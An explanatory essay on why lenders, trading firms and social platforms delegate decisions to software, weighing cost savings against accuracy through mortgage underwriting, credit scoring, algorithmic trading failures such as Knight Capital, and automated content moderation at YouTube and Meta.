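The saving of about four days may understate how much time automation saved lenders, because it comes from home purchases. Buyers and sellers often choose a closing date to suit their moves, however quickly the lender decides. Foote and colleagues found that processing times for purchase loans did not fall lastingly, but refinancing became about 10 business days faster than before 1995. They did not isolate the effect of underwriting software, so other technology may have contributed.

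### Why lenders adopted the systems

The companies selling the systems promised both lower costs and better decisions. Freddie Mac said Loan Prospector cut closing costs by $300 to $650 per loan and had "consistency and accuracy no human underwriter can match", according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. Fannie Mae claimed a 14% rise in productivity since 1995, measured as lending volume per employee across the industry. That measure rises whenever lenders work their staff harder during a refinancing boom, with or without new software.

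Some lenders saw no saving from Loan Prospector (LP). Johnson and Tzur-Ilan quote a representative of InterFirst, an early user, who said in a trade survey, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective". Each approval cost about $400 in November 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment, training and connections to their other software. Another lender said that Loan Prospector did not appear to save money after fees, but that the agencies' systems could reduce costs "in volatile periods".

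That remark suggests a way to reconcile the complaints with the cost explanation. In a quiet year, a lender with enough underwriters gains little from software that does part of their work. In a boom, the same software helps it avoid hiring and training people it will soon have to dismiss, or losing customers to a faster competitor. A lender might therefore pay for a system that loses money in most years.

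The timing of adoption fits this explanation. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. Use jumped during the refinancing boom of 1998 and levelled off at just over 60% in 2001. These figures probably understate the spread of automation, because the agencies also let some large lenders use other systems.

Cost may not explain the jump, because Desktop Underwriter's rules improved at almost the same time and better prediction could also have caused it. Loan Prospector is a useful comparison because it had used statistical rules from the start. According to the agencies' annual reports, the share of Freddie Mac's purchases that went through Loan Prospector rose from 22% in 1997 to 36% in 1998, while Desktop Underwriter's share of Fannie Mae's purchases rose from 9% to 22%. The two systems gained almost the same number of percentage points,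 although only Desktop Underwriter had just switched to a new kind of rule. This suggests that both shares rose because of the boom or something else that affected both systems, such as lenders' growing familiarity with them.

The best predictor of which system a lender chose was which agency already bought its loans, and accuracy had little to do with the choice. Freddie Mac did not recognise Desktop Underwriter's decisions and Fannie Mae did not recognise Loan Prospector's, so a lender that wanted to be able to sell to both had to pay for both systems. Fleet Mortgage sold about 60% of its loans to Fannie Mae, and a representative said that this "had a lot to do with" its choice of Desktop Underwriter. Lenders valued an "accept" because it meant that the agency would buy the loan, a motive that neither cost pressure nor perceived competence quite covers.

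The sale also changed who paid for errors. Freddie Mac bore much of the loss when a mortgage it had bought defaulted, although it could make the lender buy back a loan that broke its guidelines. In terms of the cost condition, the lender bore a small share of the loss. It would then make sense for Freddie Mac to invest in predicting default while lenders concentrated on fees, speed and whether they could sell the loan, and this is roughly what happened.

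However, lenders also used the systems for loans that they did not plan to sell to either agency. Some ran every application through one of the systems and manually underwrote whatever it did not accept. Loan Prospector users closed loans about three days faster even when the loans did not go to Freddie Mac. A lender that kept a loan bore any loss from a bad decision. That lenders used the systems anyway suggests they thought the decisions were at least good enough, since saving a few days would not justify many extra defaults.

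### How well the scores predicted default

The strongest objection to explaining all this by cost is that the statistical systems predicted default better than underwriters did. Gates and colleagues report a direct comparison using nearly 1,000 mortgages from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought from one lender under an affordable housing programme. Freddie Mac later scored the loans with a reconstruction of the 1995 version of Loan Prospector, compared the results with underwriters' ratings and checked which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on their payments.

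| Loan Prospector | Underwriters | Share of loans | Rate of serious delinquency (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 21% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 28% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 28% | 1.52 |

When Loan Prospector and the human underwriters disagreed, Loan Prospector was right far more often. Across all the loans, those the underwriters accepted had 1.03 times the average delinquency rate and those they marked "caution" had 0.96 times the average, so their ratings were almost useless for predicting who would fall behind. The loans Loan Prospector accepted had 0.21 times the average rate, and those it marked "caution" had about 1.6 times the average.

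Better prediction also let the software approve more people. The 2000 version accepted 87% of the same loans, compared with the underwriters' 52%, and the delinquency rate among the loans it accepted was still about 30% below the average.

This evidence has weaknesses. It comes from the company that built the system, and the sample is small and covers only lower-income borrowers at one lender. It also includes only loans the lender made, so it leaves out any hopeless applications that underwriters had already rejected, which could make their judgement look much worse than it was. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by selection alone, and it is consistent with the wider research on credit scores that Foote and colleagues describe.

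If the software was both cheaper in busy periods and more accurate, we cannot tell from its adoption which advantage lenders cared about. Gates and colleagues, however, recall widespread scepticism among lenders at the time about whether the systems would work and whether they were accurate. Many lenders also doubted that credit scores, which analysts had developed for unsecured debts, could predict mortgage defaults. Adoption was slow before 1998, but we would expect that whether lenders doubted the software's accuracy or doubted it would save them money.

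Desktop Underwriter is more informative because its early versions had no statistical advantage. Seventeen lenders were using it by its release in 1995, nearly twice as many as were using Loan Prospector. They may have valued its consistency or the fact that it made loans easier to sell to Fannie Mae, but they cannot have chosen it for a new way of predicting default. Lenders therefore did not need better prediction to start automating, even if it later helped the systems spread.

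### Small business loans

The cost of human judgement is clearer in small business lending, because a small loan takes a lot of work for the income it brings. In *Credit Scoring*, a mid-1990s interview, American Banker cited a Business Banking Board finding that lenders spent more than 12.5 hours processing a loan by traditional methods. Latimer Asch of Fair, Isaac, the largest seller of scoring models, said that a fully automated decision took 15 or 20 minutes, including data entry. Asch had a commercial interest in giving a low estimate, but even if the decision took an hour, the saving would be large.

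At $40 an hour, 12.5 hours of work costs $500 and 20 minutes costs about $13. Manual processing would use up half the income from the $20,000 loan in the earlier example, which earns $1,000 if the borrower repays, but only 5% of the income from a $200,000 loan at the same rate. Wells Fargo, an early leader in scored lending, had made over 200,000 small business loans worth $4 billion by June 1996, or about $20,000 each.

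Berger, Frame and Miller (2002), in *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit*, studied what happened at banks that adopted scoring. They combined a 1998 telephone survey of large US banks with data on the loans those banks made. In 1997, for loans under $100,000, adopters differed from other banks in three ways:

- Small business loans made up a share of their assets about 37% higher than the sample average would suggest, although this result was only weakly significant.
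- They charged about 0.32 percentage points more interest.
- They rated their loans as riskier.

Berger and colleagues point out that lower costs and better accuracy could each produce all three results, by making it profitable to lend to people the banks would otherwise refuse. The riskier loans therefore do not necessarily mean that the banks accepted worse decisions to save money.

In the example, a lender that spends $500 on manual processing breaks even at a default probability of 2.5%. If scoring cuts that cost to $13, the lender breaks even at about 4.9%, so it can lend to riskier applicants without predicting default any better. Suppose instead that the cost stays at $500, and a group of applicants who look alike has an average default probability of 4%. The lender refuses them all. If a better score shows that half have a 2% probability and half have 6%, the lender can accept the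 safer half. These new borrowers may still be riskier than its existing customers, and it may charge them more. In both cases the lender makes more loans, at higher average prices and with higher average risk.

Berger and colleagues looked at how banks used credit scores to try to tell whether they wanted to save money or improve accuracy. About 53% of adopters used the scores to approve or reject loans under $100,000 automatically. The researchers called a bank a "rules" bank if it bought its scores from a vendor and used them to set loan terms and make decisions automatically. They reasoned that such a bank probably wanted to save money. A "discretion" bank did none of these things and added scores to its existing methods. This raises the cost of each decision, so the bank probably wanted accuracy.

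After three years with scoring, "rules" banks had a much larger share of small business loans, charged about 0.37 percentage points more and had riskier loans. "Discretion" banks had less risky loans and showed no clear change in volume. They charged almost two percentage points more, which Berger and colleagues attribute to the cost of using scoring on top of older methods.

This is decent evidence that banks delegated decisions to cut costs and used scores as advice to make better decisions. But Berger and colleagues inferred these motives from the banks' practices, and banks were not asked for their reasons until a later survey, in 2005. The results also do not show that the "rules" banks made worse decisions. The study measured how risky the borrowers were rather than how often the bank misjudged them, and a bank that knowingly lends to riskier people at higher prices is not making an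 error.

Loans between $100,000 and $250,000 looked more like the "discretion" pattern. Scoring was associated with slightly lower prices and lower risk, and with no significant change in volume. Only one bank in the survey made automatic decisions on loans of this size. That fits the cost explanation, because the labour saved is small compared with the income from a larger loan. It also fits doubts about accuracy, because a bad decision on a larger loan costs more.

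Akhavein, Frame and White (2001), in *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations*, found that 55 of 95 large banking organisations used credit scoring for small business loans by June 1997, and that larger size was one of the clearest predictors of early adoption. Larger banks may have adopted scoring sooner because they could spread the cost of the technology over more loans. The researchers also expected earlier adoption by banks with more of their assets in small business lending, because these banks would gain most from measuring risk well. The simple correlation showed that such banks adopted later, though this may only reflect the fact that larger banks do proportionally less of this lending.

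### Automatic approval today

Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's automated underwriting systems handled about two-thirds of new American mortgages in 2023, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan. Freddie Mac still promotes its system largely on cost. In a press release, Freddie Mac (2025) said that the lenders that used its automation most spent $1,500 less per loan and finished five days sooner. Those lenders may have been more efficient to begin with.

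By contrast, few banks have automated small business lending. deBanked's *Only 10% of Banks Have a Credit-Scoring System* summarises a 2024 report by the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits. Only 10% of banks had a scoring system that could at least partly automate underwriting for some small business loans, excluding credit cards. About 3% used one to approve loans automatically, and fewer than 1% would do so for a loan of $250,000.

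These figures count banks rather than loans. Most American banks are small, so a few very large ones could approve a large share of loans automatically without changing the percentage much. Still, about 97% of banks approved no loans automatically, some three decades after Fair, Isaac offered to replace 12.5 hours of work with 20 minutes.

Low volume explains part of this. A bank that makes 50 small business loans a year would save at most about 600 hours of work, which may not justify buying new software and fitting it into existing systems. However, vendors typically charged per score rather than a flat fee, so a small bank did not have to pay for a whole scoring model on its own.

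Accuracy is also harder to establish for business loans than for mortgages. Asch said that developers wanted about 1,000 bad loans to build a scorecard, and that at most 10 lenders had enough of their own. He also advised banks to score only the kinds of applicant the model's developers had studied, and said nobody knew how well the model would work on loans of $500,000 or more. A small bank with unusual local borrowers could reasonably doubt that a national model would assess them better than its own staff could.

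According to the FDIC report, banks also tend to regard personal relationships with small business customers as one of their main competitive advantages, and they use branches and site visits to build them. Almost half of the banks had no plans to use or even consider financial technology in small business lending. For a bank that relies on these relationships, the time staff spend on an application also helps win and keep the customer, so the net saving from automatic approval is smaller than the reduction in wages.

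## Algorithmic trading

An investment firm can compare the price it paid for a share with the market's average price the same evening, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake. We would therefore expect perceived competence to drive delegation in trading, if it does so anywhere. Investment firms have handed much of their trading to software, partly to get better prices but also for other reasons.

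Traders use algorithms for two different jobs. An execution algorithm carries out an investor's decision to buy or sell by splitting a large order into small trades. An automated market maker continuously offers to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, and earns the difference, known as the spread. Gensler (2010) explained in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* that investors pick an execution algorithm from a drop-down menu on their broker's system, while market makers tend to design their own algorithms, which often act within microseconds.

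### How an algorithm splits an order

A large order can move the price against the investor who places it. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, give the example of a pension fund that wants 30,000 shares of IBM. To avoid pushing the price up, the fund might once have hired a broker to buy a few shares at a time all day on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a job that an execution algorithm also does.

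Many of these algorithms try to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of every share traded in the market over a period:

VWAP = total money paid for the shares / total number of shares traded.

Suppose a fund wants to buy 10,000 shares by the end of the day. A person at the fund chooses the stock, the number of shares, the deadline and the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm. The person can also limit the order to a percentage of market volume and decide how much of it other traders can see. The algorithm uses past trading patterns to predict how volume will be spread over the day, and splits the order to match.

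| Period | Expected share of volume | Shares the algorithm buys | Average market price | Average price the fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 50% | 5,000 | $20.00 | $20.01 |
| Midday | 20% | 2,000 | $20.10 | $20.10 |
| Afternoon | 30% | 3,000 | $20.20 | $20.19 |

If the volume prediction is right, the VWAP is $20.08. The fund pays an average of $20.082, or $20 more than the benchmark on the whole order. The fund made the decision to buy but delegated the individual trades to the algorithm. Within each period, the algorithm decides when to send each small order, for how many shares and at what price. It may offer $19.99 and wait for a seller, or pay $20.01 at once. Nobody approves these trades one by one, although the trader can cancel the rest of the order.

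A fund can match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) and still overpay, because any price increase caused by its own buying also raises the VWAP. In the extreme case, a fund that made every purchase of a stock in a day would match the VWAP exactly, whatever price it paid.

### Why execution by computer is cheaper

Execution algorithms are expensive to develop but cost very little to run on each additional order, so brokers can charge less for them than for a human trader's time. If a broker charged 3 cents a share for a human trader and 1 cent for an algorithm, a pension fund buying 30,000 shares would pay a commission of $900 for the trader or $300 for the algorithm.

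A person can handle only a limited number of orders at once. An order for 30,000 shares, split into pieces of 100, takes 300 trades, or one every 78 seconds over a trading day of six and a half hours. A trader with ten such orders would have to trade about every eight seconds without a break. An algorithm lets the same trader supervise all ten and step in when something looks wrong.

Decimalisation made this limit more serious. Until early 2001, American share prices moved in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. When the step was cut to one cent, the number of shares on offer at the best price fell sharply. If sellers who had offered 3,000 shares at one price spread them evenly over six prices a cent apart, a buyer would find only 500 at the best one. An order for all 3,000 would then need more trades, and more decisions about when to accept a slightly worse price.

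Hendershott and colleagues counted the electronic messages that placed, cancelled or reported orders on the NYSE. The average large company's stock had about 35 a minute just after decimalisation and about 250 a minute by the end of 2005. Algorithms sent many of those messages, so the increase was partly a result of automation as well as a reason for it. Even so, decimalisation's smaller price steps increased the labour an algorithm could save but did not make the algorithm any better at trading. Investment firms still care about this saving, and "increase trader productivity" is among the items they rate in a survey by The TRADE (2026).

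### The algorithm that beat two traders

Salomon Smith Barney, a Wall Street broker, tested its first trading algorithm against two of its human traders in 1999. Weisberger, who designed the algorithm, recalls in *Only For Super Nerdy Eyes* (2015) that it beat them by about 4 cents a share, measured against the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). That was roughly a third of the gap between buying and selling prices at the time.

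Weisberger asked a friend who ran a major investment firm's trading desk whether Salomon could charge an extra cent a share for trading by computer. On 30,000 shares, the client would have paid $300 more to save $1,200. The friend called him naive and said that investment firms would "never pay more for trading with computers than with actual traders", even if the computers worked better.

The friend explained that investment firms chose brokers mostly for relationships, research and banking, and Weisberger came to agree that this often makes sense. In his example, a fund trades $10 billion of shares a year through a broker whose algorithm is 0.001% worse than a rival's, which costs the fund $100,000. If the broker also gives the fund shares in a popular stock market flotation that gain $500,000 on the first day, the fund is still $400,000 better off with that broker.

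The friend also doubted that beating the VWAP reduced a fund's real trading costs, and treated the benchmark as a compliance formality. He may therefore not have fully believed that the computer was better, which weakens the story as evidence that competence did not matter. The story is also a single conversation, recalled about 15 years later by someone whose employer helped investment firms measure trading costs. It still suggests that a good test result was not enough to sell an algorithm at a higher price. If clients would not pay more for better prices, a broker's main financial reason to use the algorithm was that it needed fewer traders.

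### When a human decision comes too late

Cost and competence are even harder to separate in market making, because a slow decision there is often a wrong one. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $19.99 and sell it at $20.01 when it is worth $20.00. It earns a cent on each ordinary trade. Then news arrives that makes the share worth $20.05. Until the market maker changes its offer, anyone faster can buy at $20.01, and the market maker loses 4 cents a share. If p is the proportion of its trades that are with these faster traders, its average profit in cents per share is

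1·(1 − p) − 4·p = 1 − 5p.

It loses money once more than a fifth of its trades are of this kind. A person who understands the news perfectly but takes two seconds to type in a new price gains nothing from understanding it. Speed usually counts as a form of cost pressure because it lets an organisation make the same decisions sooner, but here it also determines whether the price is right.

The NYSE itself had a simpler reason to automate. Each stock had a specialist, a dealer who oversaw trading in it, and the specialist's clerks typed in the best available prices by hand. By 2002 the clerks were typing all day and barely keeping up. The exchange proposed letting software publish the best prices whenever they changed, partly to relieve the clerks and partly to free them and the specialists to manage a new kind of quote for large orders. Hardly anyone used the new quote, and the exchange dropped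 it in 2005 but kept the automated prices. This is a fairly clear case of delegating a task to relieve a shortage of labour, though specialists could still publish a price by hand at any time.

The exchange introduced automated quotes in stages, so Hendershott and colleagues could measure how algorithms affect a market. Six large stocks switched to automated quotes on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others followed over the next two months, and the rest switched on 27 May. The researchers followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003 and compared those that had switched with those that had not yet switched. Market-wide changes on a given day, such as rising share prices, would affect both groups.

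Faster quotes helped algorithms more than people, and message traffic rose by about 50% in the most active stocks. Among the largest companies, the effective half-spread, which is the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the buying and selling quotes, fell by 0.0017% of the share price. That is about 5% of its average level, or less than a tenth of a cent on a typical $46 share. Algorithmic trading had no significant effect on smaller companies' stocks, possibly because most of them switched to faster quotes on the same day at the end of the rollout, which left little to compare them with.

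To find out who gained, Hendershott and colleagues split the half-spread into the part that those offering prices lose to better-informed traders and the part they keep. Suppose someone buys at $20.02 when the midpoint is $20.00, and five minutes later the midpoint is $20.015. The seller has lost 1.5 cents to a buyer who traded ahead of the price rise, and keeps half a cent. After the switch, investors paid less to trade, but the firms and investors offering prices earned more because they lost much less to better-informed traders. The researchers had expected competition to reduce these earnings, and suggest that it didn't because few firms yet had good algorithms.

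These results support the idea that software was better at keeping prices up to date. But some of the measured improvement may have come from the automated quotes themselves, which encouraged algorithmic trading but also showed everyone, including human traders, new prices sooner than clerks would have typed them in. The study also dates from a time when algorithms were still fairly new, so it doesn't show whether trading firms' later spending on speed was worthwhile.

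### The crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion in market value. The American regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) investigated together. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) summarises their main finding, that an execution algorithm selling futures helped turn a market decline into a crash.

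An investment firm wanted to protect its share portfolio against further falls by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It used an algorithm that aimed to keep its sales at about 9% of market volume. This is normally a sensible way to avoid moving the price, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, volume was ten times its usual level and buyers were disappearing. Many traders were buying contracts and quickly selling them again, which raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to hold them.

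The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. With a 9% target, it would sell 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 changed hands, and 2,700 if those same contracts changed hands three times as often, even though there were no new buyers. The firm's order took about 21 minutes to complete, and Gensler thought it might have taken hours on an ordinary day.

The algorithm followed its instructions correctly, but they set no limit on price or speed that would have made it slow down or stop if the price collapsed. The exchange's software did have a working check, which paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45 p.m., after which the price began to recover.

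The firm that placed the order bore part of the cost, because it sold just under half its contracts while the price was falling. Other investors who sold near the bottom also lost money, and those who bought from them gained. The firm therefore had some reason to want a price limit, but it did not bear all the harm from leaving one out.

CME, the company that runs the exchange, rejected the emphasis on this order. In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the order was being filled. Those percentages understate the order's importance, because most of that volume came from traders who both bought and sold. Between 2:30 and 2:45 p.m., the ten largest net sellers sold about 72,000 more contracts than they bought. The firm sold roughly 35,000 as the market fell, equal to about half the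 group's net sales.

Even so, the algorithm was not the only cause. Worries about European government debt had already pushed the S&P 500 down by nearly 2% by 2 p.m. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, attributes the fall in prices to a brief period when far more investors wanted to sell than to buy. It concludes that high-frequency traders, who trade large volumes while holding very little, did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days.

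### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disabled the count, and nobody had tested the function since. The new code reused the signal that switched the old function on.

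When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out small orders for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Several cheap checks could have prevented this or limited the damage:

- A second technician could have confirmed that all eight servers had the new code.
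- Software could have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and stopped when they did not match.
- An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have blocked further orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading.

Human monitoring did not help much. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the same fault there too. Knight could have overridden the program, but it had no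 agreed procedure for when to disconnect it.

Knight paid for most of the damage, including a $12 million penalty that the SEC (2013) imposed for inadequate risk controls. Some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight bore such a large share of the cost of its errors that, under the cost condition, it should have been willing to pay for a second technician. It apparently never compared that expense with the possible loss. When it reviewed its controls, it did not consider what would happen if this program malfunctioned. In October 2011, another of its systems had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. A firm that pays for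 its errors has a reason to prevent only those it thinks might happen.

### The orders people still handle

Humans still handle a large share of big investors' trading. In the year to March 2021, people at brokers handled 44% of American institutions' share trading by volume, down from 56% in 2012, according to Global Trading's *High-Touch Equity Trading Declines*. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025* (2026), based on interviews with 253 traders at North American investment firms, puts algorithms' share of their trading in 2025 at nearly 40%. The rest includes both trades handled by people and other channels, such as networks that match buyers and sellers directly.

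Estimates for the whole market are much higher. Cocksedge (2026), in *Beyond the Data*, cites 2022 figures of 60% to 73% for the algorithmic share of American share trading. These figures include market makers and other firms that trade for themselves, which rely on speed far more than a pension fund does.

Low commissions have not been enough for execution algorithms to take over trading. The share of trading that American investors sent through electronic channels stayed at about 38% from 2009 to 2016, according to Greenwich Associates (2016). Human traders still earned brokers most of their commissions. In Europe, where algorithms now handle about 35% of volume, Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) sees signs of a plateau and reports that many firms will pay extra for a person to find willing buyers and sellers, manage complicated orders or relieve an overstretched desk.

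A fund making a block trade, in which a large number of shares change hands at once, can save money by paying a higher commission to a human broker. Suppose the fund wants 500,000 shares of a $40 stock that trades a million shares a day. An algorithm that keeps to 10% of volume would need five days, during which other traders might notice the buying and raise their prices. A broker who knows which investors own the stock may find one willing to sell the whole amount. The fund would pay an extra $10,000 if the broker's commission were 2 cents a share higher, but an extra $100,000 if the algorithm pushed the average price up by half a percent.

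A broker can also buy the shares with its own money and take the risk of reselling them, a service that splitting an order well does not replace. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Investors and Brokers Are Benefiting from Rebound in Canadian Equity Trading* notes that this service still matters to Canadian institutions for harder-to-trade stocks.

Block trades are some of the better evidence that perceived competence influences the choice between people and algorithms. Investors turn down a cheaper system when they think a person will get a better result, and the fund loses money if they are wrong. Relationships complicate this evidence, as they did in 1999, because a fund may also send a difficult order to a human trader to stay on good terms with the broker.

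Newer AI has not yet changed algorithmic trading much. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) surveyed 34 professionals at American brokers in spring 2026 and found that about a third of brokers used AI to adjust algorithms as they traded, but only 6% used it to choose a trading strategy. About half expected to hire more people to cover their trading desks. Traders think that AI agents able to do their jobs are "a long way off", according to St. Clair (2026). They cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they also have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs.

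## Content moderation

Cost pressure has been strong in content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. We would expect this, because platforms make far more decisions than lenders do and bear less of the harm from their mistakes than trading firms, which lose their own money when their software makes a bad trade. When a platform deletes a harmless video or leaves up a threat, most of the harm falls on other people. But platforms have also cut automation back when they thought it made too many mistakes.

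### From upload to appeal

Moderation usually starts with matching, which mostly repeats decisions that people have already made. Software compares each upload with material that reviewers have rejected and removes any copies. YouTube removes re-uploaded videos this way, while a reviewer assesses other videos that its systems flag.

To screen new material, a platform needs a classifier, a program that learns from past decisions to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform sets two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the higher one and refers those between the two to human reviewers. Posts below the lower threshold stay up unless a user reports them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in *How We Review Content* (2020) that it had put automation first for spam for years and would now do the same for all types of violation, removing more posts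 automatically when there was an "extremely high likelihood of violation".

Meta ranks the posts referred to reviewers by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, so a mildly offensive post that hardly anyone sees may wait a long time. People whose posts are removed can appeal, and Meta restores a post if it agrees that the removal was a mistake.

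### Moving the removal threshold

Suppose users upload a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules, and a classifier scores them as follows.

| Score | Posts | Break the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 4,000 | 3,900 | 100 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 400 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Below 0.50 | 989,000 | 1,000 | 988,000 |

Reviewers take a minute per post and misjudge 5% of harmless posts and 5% of harmful ones. The platform can choose the removal threshold and whether to employ reviewers for the doubtful posts.

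| Arrangement | Reviewer hours | Harmless posts removed | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove at 0.95, review down to 0.50 | 117 | 195 | 1,255 |
| Remove at 0.80, review down to 0.50 | 67 | 575 | 1,125 |
| Remove at 0.95, no reviewers | 0 | 100 | 6,100 |
| Remove at 0.50, no reviewers | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

*Results before any appeals.*

Lowering the removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 saves 50 hours of work. It also removes 380 more harmless posts, because reviewers would have left most of them up. Slightly fewer violations stay up, since the software now removes some that reviewers would have missed.

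If a reviewer costs $15 an hour, the platform saves $750, or just under $2 for each extra harmless post it removes. It saves money overall if each wrongful removal costs it less than that. Someone who sells through Instagram might lose much more than $2 when a post is removed, but Meta bears little of that loss.

### Why people cannot check every post

Meta had revenue of $51.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2025). According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. If that means at least 200 billion, Meta's revenue was at most 26 cents per piece, while a one-minute review at $15 an hour costs 25 cents.

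Reviewing all 200 billion would therefore cost $50 billion, nearly all of Meta's revenue, and require almost seven million full-time reviewers. Even at $3 an hour, it would cost $10 billion, about half of the quarter's operating profit. Full review would not guarantee accuracy either. If reviewers in the example above wrongly removed one harmless post in 500, they would delete 1,980 of them, about as many as the software does at its lowest threshold.

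Checking only the posts that software selects for removal is much cheaper. Meta removed less than 1% of content that quarter, so a minute of human review for each removal would have cost at most $500 million on the same assumptions, or about 1% of revenue. With 900 billion pieces of content, the cost would be about 4% of revenue. Posts would also stay up while they waited for a reviewer, which matters if they are spreading fast. Platforms have too many posts for people to read most of them, but they could still have a person approve each removal. They remove posts without human approval partly for speed and partly to save money, which for Meta could amount to billions of dollars a year.

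Missed violations can cost a platform more than wrongful removals do, because advertisers and governments notice them. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* warns advertisers that AI moderation raises the risk of their ads appearing beside harmful content. X, formerly Twitter, sued a research group that had documented hate speech on the platform, claiming the group had driven away advertisers and cost it "tens of millions of dollars". The lawsuit failed in March 2024, as APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* recounts. In the EU, the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. These fines are for systemic failures rather than single missed posts, so they give platforms a reason to limit the total number of missed violations without getting each case right.

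These pressures give platforms a reason to set a low threshold for removing content, much as a bank that must refund stolen money has a reason to block too many card payments.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, as the pandemic kept staff out of offices, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some content without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) later described the company's two options. YouTube could limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let its software "cast a wider net" and accept that this would also remove some harmless videos.

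In areas such as violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy in order to catch more suspected violations, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Total removals roughly doubled, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020) gives the numbers of appeals and restored videos.

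| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 165,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | About 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

*YouTube's figures. The first-quarter number of appeals follows from the videos restored and the success rate.*

Successful appeals rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. The true error rate was probably higher in both quarters, because uploaders appealed against fewer than 3% of removals. Many uploaders may never have noticed that their videos were gone. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube had also mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. This protected creators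 from the software's mistakes but gave them less reason to appeal.

The episode works as a natural experiment because the supply of reviewers changed suddenly and the software did not. YouTube delegated more decisions to its software because it was short of people, not because it had come to think the software better than its staff. It said that its systems' decisions were "in some cases less accurate than human review".

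This is weaker evidence about saving money as a motive. With few reviewers available, YouTube had to choose between options like those in the last two rows of the worked example. In that example, the wide net removes far more harmless posts than the cautious option, but makes 3,000 errors in total compared with 6,200. YouTube may well have thought it was making the best decisions it could without its staff. And it had sent them home to protect their health, not to cut its wage bill.

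YouTube's next decision fits the competence explanation better. It put people back on some of the work within months, although keeping the wider automation would have saved their wages. In YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators*, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, says that machines lack the human ability to understand cultural context and nuance. YouTube sent returning reviewers to the areas where it thought they would have the most effect. The pandemic also changed what people uploaded and watched, and there was no control group, so we cannot attribute every change in the figures to the missing reviewers.

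### Meta cuts back its filters

Meta reduced its automated enforcement in January 2025, although it had the software to continue. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its filters would focus on illegal content and serious violations, and that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before they removed anything. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user's report. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes the announcement and notes that Meta was expanding its use of generative AI at the same time.

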